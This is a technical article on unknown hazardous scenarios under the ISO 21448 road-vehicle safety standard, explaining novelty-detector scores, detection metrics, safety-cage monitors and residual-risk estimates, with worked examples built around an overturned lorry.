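# Unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448 and the limits of novelty detection as evidence

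## The four scenario areas of ISO 21448 and how novelty detectors work

ISO 21448 is an international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from a driving system that works as built but whose specification or technical performance falls short. For example, an automatic braking system without defects can still fail to brake for something its designers did not foresee. Developers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether the scenario is known and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in it. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the most difficult because nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of.

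Some engineers hope to handle unknown unsafe scenarios with a novelty detector, a component that scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Others doubt that a detector's test results provide much evidence about dangers nobody has identified. The disagreement depends largely on what "unknown" means in ISO 21448 and on what a detector measures.

The idea behind ISO 21448 came up during the revision of the functional safety standard ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, when, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), it became clear that the limits of a piece of equipment could lead to a breach of a safety goal without any failure in the vehicle. ISO (2019) first issued a provisional document, ISO/PAS 21448, aimed at emergency braking and driver assistance. The full standard followed in June 2022 and covers all levels of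 driving automation, from Level 1, where the system shares the driving with a human, to Level 5, where it drives everywhere alone. ISO's catalogue entry (2022) lists this edition as due for revision.

ISO 21448 is voluntary, but regulators rely on it. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in the standard. Under German rules for autonomous vehicles, compliance with it is enough for a safety assessment to count as state of the art.

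### Dangerous without a fault

ISO 26262 addresses the risk from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. For example, a memory chip may fail, or a programming error may send the wrong value to the brakes, so that the vehicle departs from its intended behaviour. Engineers apply the standard to guard against such departures. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that these engineers implicitly assume a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

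That assumption easily fails on a public road. Radar measurements contain "ghosts", echoes of objects that are not there, and direct sunlight blinds cameras. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses these two examples to distinguish functional safety, which covers broken components, from SOTIF, which covers the limits of sensing and decision-making. An inspection after such a crash would find no broken parts. Faulty logic can also cause a crash when every part works, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a vehicle can fully satisfy ISO 26262 and still cause accidents.

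ISO (2022) gives three example causes of danger in a fault-free system: the function may be unable to perceive its environment correctly, it may lack robustness when sensor inputs or surroundings vary, or its decision-making may produce behaviour that people do not expect. ISO adds that all three are particularly relevant to machine learning. In a hand-written program for recognising lorries, a reviewer could read the rules and find flaws. A trained network instead contains millions of numerical weights fitted to examples, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them which lorries it will fail to recognise.

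The boundary between the two standards is not entirely clear. A network that misses lorries could be called a systematic fault, as ISO acknowledges, but ISO treats the two subjects separately because they need different countermeasures. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, observe that both standards can apply to the shortcomings of individual components, and that ISO 26262 does not yet adequately cover those of AI components. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes some other dangers, including cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of a function.

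### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 describes harm as the result of a causal chain, and one example can illustrate the whole chain. A car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h on a clear morning. Ahead, a lorry lies on its side across the lane, with its white roof facing the approaching traffic.

In one such crash in Taiwan, a Tesla hit an overturned lorry on a highway. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) simulates that crash to stress-test the perception software of the Apollo driving system. *Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles* (2024) attributes a collision with an overturned white lorry to a system that mistook the lorry for a cloud. The example does not depend on that explanation, and its details from here on are invented.

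In ISO 21448, a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everything in them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, together with the actions and events that lead from one to the next and the vehicle's goals. For example, the car's approach to the lorry is a scenario that runs from the moment the lorry comes into view until the car has stopped or struck it.

A triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Here it is the lorry's appearance as a flat white surface, whereas the training images of lorries show doors, wheels and lights. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object as part of the triggering condition, along with anything that helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

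A white roof causes harm only in combination with a functional insufficiency, of which ISO 21448 recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers wrote down. For example, the requirements might not mention vehicles lying on their sides. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability. For example, the object detector might be unable to recognise a lorry from its roof. The standard calls such a shortcoming a *potential* functional insufficiency until somebody has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

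When the triggering condition activates the shortcoming, the camera's object detector outputs nothing where the lorry is. ISO 21448 calls this an output insufficiency. The car may still avoid a crash, because it also has radar. But suppose the radar software discards echoes from stationary objects, to keep the car from braking for every bridge and road sign, and so misses the lorry too. Neither shortcoming would have caused the resulting crash alone. ISO 21448 classes a shortcoming that causes harm only in combination with another element's shortcoming as a multiple-point functional insufficiency, and one that can cause harm by itself as a single-point functional insufficiency.

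How long an error lasts also matters. Missing a single camera frame does little harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima criticise the standard's basic model for not distinguishing momentary errors from persistent ones. At 110 km/h the car covers about 31 metres a second and, braking firmly at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 78 metres to stop. If the detector first registers the lorry at 40 metres, the car will still crash.

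The hazardous behaviour here is that the car holds its speed. Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour, although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all rely on it. Because defining it through those terms would be circular, they start from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. They stress that behaviour includes omissions, such as failing to brake, as well as actions, such as swerving.

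The behaviour creates a hazard, the potential for a collision. The hazard becomes a hazardous event when the scenario contains conditions in which it can lead to harm. Here, that condition is the lorry blocking the lane. If the lorry had come to rest on the verge, the same failure to recognise it would have hurt nobody. At Level 2, where the system steers and brakes while the driver supervises, the driver can still stop the car if attentive but not if asleep. Under ISO 21448, sleeping is indirect misuse, which does not cause the behaviour but makes it harder to control. At Level 4, the system must regain control without a driver's help. If control fails, the result is harm, meaning injury to people.

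Several layers can fail together in a real crash. *Savvy* (2024) summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla passed beneath a lorry crossing its path. The automated control system did not identify the lorry, the car did not slow down, the collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency brake did not activate.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's refinement is to sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the step from behaviour to harm. The lorry's presence affects both. The colour of its roof affects only the camera image, while low road friction affects only how the encounter ends. A detector that works on camera images can respond to the lorry and its colour, but not to friction that leaves no trace in the image.

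An acceptance criterion is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". In the lorry example, it might be that the car injures people in collisions with stationary obstacles no more often per million kilometres than human drivers do. A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as a certain number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. Deriving the target from the criterion requires statistics and a fair number of assumptions. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, must satisfy the criterion.

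### The four areas

Clause 4 of the standard divides all relevant scenarios into four areas. The table illustrates each area with variants of the motorway example, all for one imaginary car.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| The developers know the scenario | Area 1: a lorry stands upright in the lane and the car brakes | Area 2: a lorry stands in dense fog, and tests have shown that the camera misses it |
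| The developers do not know the scenario | Area 4: a lorry has shed a boat onto the road, nobody considered this, and the car brakes | Area 3: a lorry lies on its side, nobody considered this, and the car does not brake |

Area 3 holds the unknown hazardous scenarios. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise the standard's aims. Developers evaluate the risk in Area 2 and lower it by modifying the function. For Area 3, they have to reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour to an acceptable level through a suitable verification and validation strategy. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and mitigating it moves it to Area 1. Identifying a hazard, such as an overturned lorry,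 does not make it less dangerous until engineers change something.

Papers based on the 2019 document refer to "known unsafe" and "unknown unsafe" scenarios, but the 2022 edition replaces "unsafe" with "hazardous" and "triggering event" with "triggering condition". The draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment already refers to unknown hazardous scenarios in the title of Clause 11. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) still uses "unknown/unsafe" for Area 3. "Hazardous" fits better because a scenario belongs on the right-hand side of the table if it causes hazardous behaviour, whether or not anybody gets hurt.

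Reichenbächer and colleagues highlight the standard's warning that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its consequences are, so a smaller Area 3 does not necessarily mean a safer car.

Fixing scenarios can shrink Area 3 by much more than it reduces the frequency of hazardous encounters. Suppose Area 3 contains 1,001 scenarios. One occurs once in ten million kilometres. The other thousand each occur once in ten billion kilometres, so together they also occur once in ten million. A developer who found and fixed those thousand would shrink Area 3 by 99.9 per cent but only halve the frequency of hazardous encounters.

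Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, report that the standard suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no method or metric for determining how large the hazardous set is. They also distinguish logical scenarios, which give ranges (a car drives at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses), from concrete ones, which fix every value. The number of concrete scenarios in a logical one depends on how finely the tester divides the ranges. A statement that Area 3 has lost half its scenarios therefore means little unless the reader knows how the scenarios were divided.

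Whether a scenario is "unknown" always depends on whose knowledge is meant and at what time. ISO notes that a functional insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's lifecycle, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) draws the distinction for scenarios at the start of the SOTIF analysis. One manufacturer may have studied overturned lorries for years while a competitor has never considered them. For the competitor, the scenario leaves Area 3 when one of its engineers reads a report of such a crash. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes software that flags an Area 3 scenario whenever a simulated layout makes a vehicle violate its safety limits, but once the developers have looked at the flagged layout, the scenario is known and belongs in Area 2.

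Whether a scenario is hazardous also depends on the vehicle. A car with a laser scanner that registers any solid surface ahead might stop for the lorry without trouble. For that car, the same scenario would lie in Area 1 or Area 4.

An unknown scenario doesn't have to contain anything strange. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) traces unknown critical scenarios to either a factor that nobody considered or a combination of known factors that nobody considered together. The second source is very large, since fifty known factors give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. For example, developers may have tested overturned lorries, low sun and wet roads separately but never all at once.

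"Unknown" and "out-of-distribution" are different properties, though writers sometimes treat them as the same. A scenario is unknown if people have not identified it, while an input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples from outside the training distribution as its example of the unsafe and unknown category. But a training set of millions of images may include several overturned lorries even though no engineer has analysed that scenario. Engineers may also have written a report on overturned lorries without adding any pictures of them to the training set. How often the two properties coincide on real roads is an empirical question.

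### What Clauses 5 to 13 require

The working part of the standard runs from Clause 5 to Clause 13.

- Clause 5: the developer specifies the function and designs the system. This includes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, such as dry motorways in daylight.
- Clause 6: the developer identifies hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, whatever their cause, evaluates their severity and controllability, and sets acceptance criteria.
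- Clause 7: the developer looks for the causes, that is, potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and estimates whether the system's response to them is acceptable.
- Clause 8: where the risk is too high, the developer modifies the system, restricts the function, arranges to hand control to a driver or counters foreseeable misuse, and then updates the specification.
- Clause 9: the developer defines a strategy for verification and validation, with validation targets and a justification of the effort behind each method.
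- Clause 10: the developer evaluates the known scenarios by testing sensing, planning, actuation and finally the integrated system.
- Clause 11: the developer evaluates the unknown scenarios and has to demonstrate, with sufficient confidence, that the residual risk from the hazardous ones meets the acceptance criteria.
- Clause 12: the developer reviews the accumulated evidence and arrives at a recommendation on release.
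- Clause 13: the developer sets up field monitoring before release and runs it during operation.

If the risk fails the criteria at any stage, the work returns to Clause 8 and then to the specification. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers create tests by combining a triggering condition with an operational situation. For example, they might combine the white roof with a blocked lane at motorway speed.

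Clause 11 calls for an evaluation of unknown scenarios, which in practice means that developers search for them. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention one permitted method, varying the parameters of relevant scenarios systematically or at random to look for new ones. The requirements give developers a lot of freedom. Putze and colleagues observe that binding "shall" statements appear only in the subsections on objectives, and that none of Clauses 6, 7 and 9 requires risk to be quantified.

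An engineer can use a novelty detector at two points in this sequence. Under Clause 8, the engineer can install it as a modification of the system. Its alarm could then start a fallback, which the standard defines to include a response to a detected functional insufficiency. In that response, the driver or the system either continues driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop. Under Clause 11, the engineer can also cite the detector's test results as evidence about Area 3 in the safety case, which is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use.

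### Score, threshold, alarm

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses nested regions to explain why detectors are needed. The outermost region is everything a vehicle could encounter. It contains the ODD, which in turn contains the part that the trained model covers, and that part has holes. The paper's example is a traffic-sign recogniser for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign with too few training images for the model to learn it is inside the ODD but outside the model's coverage. A sign that the model failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training is a hole in the coverage.

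The case of the overturned lorry is similar to that of the rare European sign. The car is on a motorway, in daylight, at a permitted speed, so a check of location, weather and speed against the ODD finds nothing unusual. Only a method that compares the image with the training data could detect the anomaly.

To make that comparison, a novelty detector computes a number s(x) from the input x, which should be higher for less familiar inputs. Engineers choose a threshold t in advance, and the detector raises an alarm if s(x) is at least t. Detectors differ only in how they compute s(x).

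The oldest of the common scores uses the network's own confidence. A classifier with K classes computes a raw value, or logit, for each class: f_1, f_2 and so on up to f_K. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_K))

The novelty score is one minus the largest of these probabilities, because a network should spread its probability over several classes when an input fits none of them well. Hodge and colleagues credit the use of the maximum softmax probability to Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel.

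Often it does not, and one reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A network with the classes car, lorry and motorcycle might compute the logits 5, 10 and 5 for an upright lorry, and 0, 5 and 0 for the overturned one, which is much weaker evidence for every class. The differences are the same, so in both cases the probability of "lorry" is 0.987 and the novelty score is 0.013.

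The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log(exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_K))

and familiar inputs should have low energy. The upright lorry gets −10.01 and the overturned one −5.01, so a threshold of −7 would separate them. The advantage lasts only as long as unfamiliar inputs do produce small logits, and nothing in ordinary training guarantees that. Developers can also train a network specifically as an energy model, but Hodge and colleagues relay a warning from the originators of one such method that these models are hard to train effectively.

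Both scores require logits. If the object detector proposes no region where the roof is, it produces no logits for the roof, so neither score can be computed there. Engineers can avoid this problem by scoring every pixel or the whole image.

Distance scores set the class probabilities aside. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers, the feature vector z(x), and similar images tend to lie close together. Engineers record where the training images of each class lie and measure how far a new image is from the nearest group. A common version is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

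d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z(x) − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z(x) − m_c)

where m_c is the average feature vector of class c and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features scatter and in which directions. Dividing by the scatter makes a deviation count for more in a direction where training images hardly vary. The weak spot is the features themselves. A network trained to tell cars from lorries keeps whatever helps with that task, and it may have thrown away the very thing that makes an overturned lorry odd. Hodge and colleagues add that clustering and distance methods often scale badly to data with many dimensions and often make assumptions about the data's distribution that may not hold.

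Reconstruction error comes from a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Developers train it on familiar images only, on the theory that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. With n pixels x_i and rebuilt pixels y_i, the score is the mean squared error:

r(x) = ((x_1 − y_1)² + … + (x_n − y_n)²) / n

The lorry's smooth, white, rectangular roof is very easy to compress and reconstruct. An autoencoder trained on skies and concrete may reproduce it almost perfectly and return a low score, while returning a high score for an ordinary tree with thousands of leaves.

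The four scores also differ in how closely they depend on the network they monitor. Hodge and colleagues call a detector a filter if it uses the model's own features, and a wrapper if it is a second algorithm around the model. A filter takes little computation, but its performance is tied to the model's, so a flaw in what the model has learned can spoil both the recognition of the lorry and the alarm about it. A wrapper is more independent of the model but needs extra computation.

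### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, engineers collect inputs that should raise an alarm and inputs that should not, and count the errors. The miss rate is the share of inputs that should raise an alarm but do not. The detection rate is 100 per cent minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of inputs that should not raise an alarm but do.

The table below shows invented results for a detector that scored 20 familiar and 20 novel camera frames. The last two columns give the error rates if the threshold is set at that row's score, so that every frame at or above that score raises an alarm.

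| Score | Familiar frames | Novel frames | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 5 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and no row in the table has few of both. Because the result depends so much on the threshold, researchers like to report a figure that does not, usually the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked novel frame scores higher than a randomly picked familiar frame, with a tie counting as half. The table gives 400 such pairs. The novel frame scores higher in 336 and ties in 39, so the AUROC is 355.5 / 400, or about 0.89. Random guessing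 would get 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a vehicle runs with only one, so researchers often also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.89, but to catch 19 of the 20 novel frames its threshold has to drop to 0.3, where 40% of familiar frames raise an alarm. That is too many for passengers to accept. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers state their requirements as a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, because a requirement for "a robust OOD detector" doesn't specify anything to measure.

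This figure is usually called FPR95, but researchers use that abbreviation for two different measures. Some treat the novel inputs as the positives, as the calculation above does, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent of the novel ones. Many others treat the familiar inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. For the detector and frames in the table, the first measure is 40 per cent and the second, at a threshold of 0.9, is 50 per cent.

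These rates also don't account for how rare novelty is on the road. Half of the frames in the table are novel. If one frame in 100,000 is novel on the road, a threshold of 0.7 produces roughly 13,000 false alarms for every correct one.

Finally, the rates are measured per frame, whereas a crash depends on the whole encounter. A car approaching the overturned lorry records dozens of frames of it, but successive frames of its white roof look much alike, so whatever keeps the score low in the first frame will probably keep it low in the next nine. The chance of ten misses in a row is therefore probably much higher than the roughly one in a million it would be if each frame had an independent 25 per cent chance of a miss.

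## The view that runtime alarms make unknown hazards safe

People who believe novelty detectors make unknown hazards safe start from the fact that a vehicle can avoid a danger without identifying it. In the example of the overturned lorry, the object detector misses the white roof, but the car can still stop if a novelty detector raises an alarm.

Li, Shao and Wang (2023), in *Key Challenges and Chinese Solutions for SOTIF in Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, argue that developers will struggle to remove all the residual risk before release, because rare driving scenarios are too varied to anticipate and testing over billions of kilometres is too expensive. They therefore propose a second system that runs alongside the driving system. It monitors how accurately the car detects and responds to objects, whether its AI models are working properly and whether it is obeying traffic rules, and it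 starts a protective response when something goes wrong.

The main attraction of runtime alarms is that one alarm might cover many different hazards, such as an overturned lorry and a boat on the road, that would otherwise need separate fixes. In the earlier example of 1,001 unknown scenarios, a developer had to find and fix a thousand of them to halve the frequency of hazardous encounters. A detector that caught half of all the encounters, and always brought the car to a safe stop, would achieve the same reduction without anyone identifying any of the scenarios.

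A runtime alarm can make an unknown hazard safe only if the response to it does not depend on identifying the object. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs. The network cannot classify the dog correctly however often it tries, so the paper advises against any recovery action that relies on getting a better prediction. Stopping is suitable because it is the right response whether the object is a dog, a boat or a lorry.

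### From Area 3 to Area 4

Suppose the detector works and the car stops short of the lorry. The developers still have not thought of overturned lorries, so the scenario remains unknown, but the car no longer behaves hazardously in it. This moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 4. Scenarios usually move from Area 3 to Area 2 and then to Area 1 instead.

The move counts as progress under ISO 21448. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes the main objective of SOTIF as increasing the share of operational scenarios that end safely while keeping the system reasonably available. Scenarios in Area 4 count toward that share just as those in Area 1 do. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* also lists fail-safe mechanisms among the measures developers can take.

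The standard's definition of fallback also supports the view, because it includes responses to a detected functional insufficiency, as well as to a failure or the detection of potentially hazardous behaviour. A novelty detector registers an unfamiliar image, which suggests only that the object detector may have a functional insufficiency, so strictly it detects none of these triggers. But ISO's own examples are an exit from the ODD and a sensor blocked by ice, which it describes as conditions that *can* lead to hazardous behaviour. An unfamiliar image is arguably the same kind of condition.

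ISO/TS 14812 defines fallback more narrowly. Its definition, quoted in FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an online taxonomy of automated mobility, gives two triggers: a violation of the ODD's limits and a system failure that affects driving. The car approaching the lorry is inside its ODD and nothing in it has failed, so neither trigger applies. ISO (2024) has also published minimum requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring a vehicle to a minimal risk condition. That document does not cover how a vehicle detects failures and decides to start such a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible reasons for starting one. A developer can cite ISO 21448 to support using a novelty alarm, but these definitions do not specify how reliable the alarm has to be.

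The detector may also move only part of a logical scenario from Area 3 to Area 4. It might flag the white roof against a dark road but miss it against a bright sky. The first concrete scenario would then belong to Area 4 and the second to Area 3. To judge how much the detector helps overall, an assessor needs to know how often it flags hazardous encounters on the road.

### The safety cage

Engineers call the usual design a safety cage or a supervisor. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a safety envelope around a neural network.

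In the lorry example, the camera sends each frame to both the object detector and the supervisor. The supervisor computes the novelty score s(x) and compares it with the threshold t. To avoid braking for a single odd frame, it might wait until five frames in a row score above t before raising an alarm. While the score stays low, the planning software uses the object detector's output as usual. When the supervisor raises an alarm, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

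The minimal risk condition depends on the vehicle and the reason for the alarm. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, contrasts a motorway car that has a minor sensor fault with a slow urban shuttle whose forward laser scanner is damaged. The car may pull onto the hard shoulder, stop gently and switch on its hazard lights, whereas the shuttle may have to stop immediately.

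The arrangement of two controllers and a switch is established in robotics, where engineers call it the Simplex architecture. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) implements it for mobile robots. An advanced controller does the normal work, and a safe controller, which might use only reliable sensors, can take the robot to a safe state. A decision module monitors the robot's state, switches to the safe controller when necessary, and switches back when the advanced controller can resume.

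This design appeals to anyone writing a safety case because it allows the advanced controller to be too complicated to verify. The assessor only has to trust the decision module and the safe controller, which can both be small. In *SOTER on ROS*, the decision module is a certified monitor, and its certification guarantees that it will detect faulty behaviour.

A novelty detector cannot easily offer that guarantee. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a monitor on a mobile factory robot that can. The robot must not collide with a person, and engineers can turn this safety objective into a rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle the laser senses. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so a novelty detector uses a learned or statistical score instead, which will sometimes be wrong.

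*Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor for an autonomous car cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive at once. A verifiable monitor is small enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing, a tolerant one does not intervene needlessly, and a sensitive one intervenes whenever it could avert a collision. For example, a monitor that uses a laser scanner has to ignore snowflakes, but the algorithm that distinguishes them from real obstacles makes the monitor harder to verify. A novelty detector has the same problem. Lowering its threshold makes it more sensitive but less tolerant, and a better score usually requires a more complicated model, which is harder to verify.

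None of this rules out the safety cage, but it does mean that developers have to specify the detector as carefully as any other safety component. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out what they should write down for each monitored condition. For the lorry, a specification along those lines might read as follows:

- Assumption: the camera image resembles the training data.
- Signal: the novelty score, updated ten times a second.
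- Decision rule: five consecutive scores of at least 0.7.
- Response and deadline: firm braking, starting within half a second of the first high score.
- Authority: the supervisor confirms the event and decides when normal driving may resume.

The same paper warns that monitors themselves fail, for instance because their information is out of date or they produce too many alerts. It says developers should also specify what happens when a monitor fails.

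### Online risk scores for SOTIF

A cage with a single threshold has only two settings, normal driving and fallback. Some researchers have instead proposed graded scores that the planning software could use to slow the car slightly when its perception is uncertain and stop it only when the uncertainty is high.

"SOTIF entropy" is one such score. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the risk to a vehicle into external risk, the chance of colliding with something, and inherent risk, which comes from the limitations of the vehicle's own algorithms. Most driving systems estimate only the external risk, from the type, position and speed of the objects around them. The perception software supplies that information, so if it misses a lorry, the calculated risk of hitting that lorry is zero.

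To estimate the inherent risk of perception, Peng and colleagues use a deep ensemble, which is a group of networks that developers train for the same task from different random starting points. They apply it to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. If the networks disagree about an object, their shared training has probably not settled what it is. Entropy turns the disagreement into a number. For averaged class probabilities p_1 to p_K, the standard formula is

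H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely.

Suppose the only two options are "lorry" and "background". For an upright lorry, the networks might give average probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, which yields an entropy of about 0.10 with natural logarithms. For the white roof, their outputs might differ and average 0.4 and 0.6, which yields 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. This high entropy would signal to the planner that there might be an obstacle ahead. But all the networks learned from the same images, so they could all miss the lorry. If they all give "background" a probability near 1, the entropy is close to zero and the car keeps going.

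Peng and colleagues combine this perception risk with the collision risk and pass the result to the decision-making software. They tested the system on several critical scenarios with hardware in the loop, meaning real computing hardware connected to a simulated environment, and found that it could monitor and reduce risk in real time. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but because the researchers chose the scenarios, the results cannot be used to estimate how often it would work on unknown ones.

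Peng and colleagues also cite figures that suggest a limit to what monitoring perception can achieve. In 3,695 reports of human takeovers (disengagements) from road tests in California in 2020, about 90 per cent of the disengagements came from SOTIF problems in software. Of those problems, 14 per cent involved perception and 35 per cent involved planning. Disengagements are not crashes, and the proportions may differ among dangerous events. But a car can plan badly even when it has perceived the scene correctly, and a novelty detector for images cannot be expected to raise an alarm in that case. Peng and colleagues' proposal therefore includes separate risk estimates for prediction and planning.

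Other scores are based on the possible harm instead of the algorithm's uncertainty. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) summarises a framework by Edward Schwalb, in which the vehicle continuously monitors imminent hazards and chooses the action that maximises the time until they materialise. In *Uncertainty-Aware Probabilistic Risk Quantification of SOTIF for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk that a vehicle will violate its safety constraints and the expected severity.

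### What the miss rate is worth

A simple formula shows how much an alarm could reduce the danger. Let λ be the rate of unknown hazardous events, that is, encounters in which the car would behave hazardously if it had no detector. The detector misses a share m of them, and these λm events happen as before. It catches the other λ(1 − m), but the response fails in a share r of those, which leaves λ(1 − m)r. Finally, the alarms cause some harm of their own, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. If they cause a events per million kilometres, then

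Residual rate = λ[m + (1 − m)r] + a

Putze and colleagues propose decomposing risk in this general way to validate SOTIF quantitatively. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) breaks down vehicle requirements into requirements on the perception system.

To isolate the effect of the miss rate, suppose that λ is 1 per million kilometres, the response never fails and alarms never cause harm. Then r = a = 0, and the residual rate is λm.

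| | Residual rate per million km | Events a year in a fleet driving 100 million km |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 | 100 |
| Detector with m = 60% | 0.6 | 60 |
| Detector with m = 5% | 0.05 | 5 |

The fleet has an event every 20 million kilometres on average with the better detector and every 1.7 million with the worse one, a twelvefold difference. If the acceptance criterion were 0.1 events per million kilometres, a vehicle with the better detector would meet it and one with the worse detector would not, even though the two might be identical in every other respect. This is the best argument for treating a detector's performance as evidence about Area 3.

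The twelvefold ratio does not depend on λ, but whether a detector meets the criterion does. If unknown hazardous events were ten times as common as assumed, the better detector would leave 0.5 events per million kilometres and fail too. So a low miss rate shows that the detector removes most of the unknown danger, but not how much remains.

The values of r and a also matter, because the detector reduces the total only if λ(1 − m)(1 − r) is greater than a, which follows from subtracting the residual rate from λ. The miss rate m is defined over whole encounters, in the proportions in which they occur on real roads. Critics doubt that anybody can measure it for events that nobody has identified, and published experiments generally measure a substitute.

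### Rejecting doubtful pixels

Henriksson and colleagues' 2023 study links a detector to an explicit safety requirement. It concerns semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, person or lorry. The researchers took three networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and tested whether rejecting doubtful pixels would make the remaining labels more reliable.

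They first ran the networks on training images and collected the outputs for up to a million correctly labelled pixels in each of 19 classes. A new pixel's novelty score was its Mahalanobis distance from the collected outputs for its predicted class. The system rejected the pixel if this distance exceeded a threshold.

They measured risk as one minus the intersection over union (IoU). The IoU is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. Coverage was the share of labelled pixels that still received a prediction. Their hypothetical safety requirement was at most 15 per cent risk and at least 50 per cent coverage.

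The study used four driving datasets, including images from Cityscapes itself that the networks had not trained on. The table shows the risk before rejection and the share of pixels left after rejection reduced the risk to 15 per cent. PSPNet and DeepLab are network designs, and MobileNet and ResNet are two versions of DeepLab's image-processing core.

| Test images | Risk before rejection | Pixels kept: PSPNet | Pixels kept: DeepLab, MobileNet | Pixels kept: DeepLab, ResNet |
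|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 18–20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 25–29% | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 31–47% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 43–53% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 43–58% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

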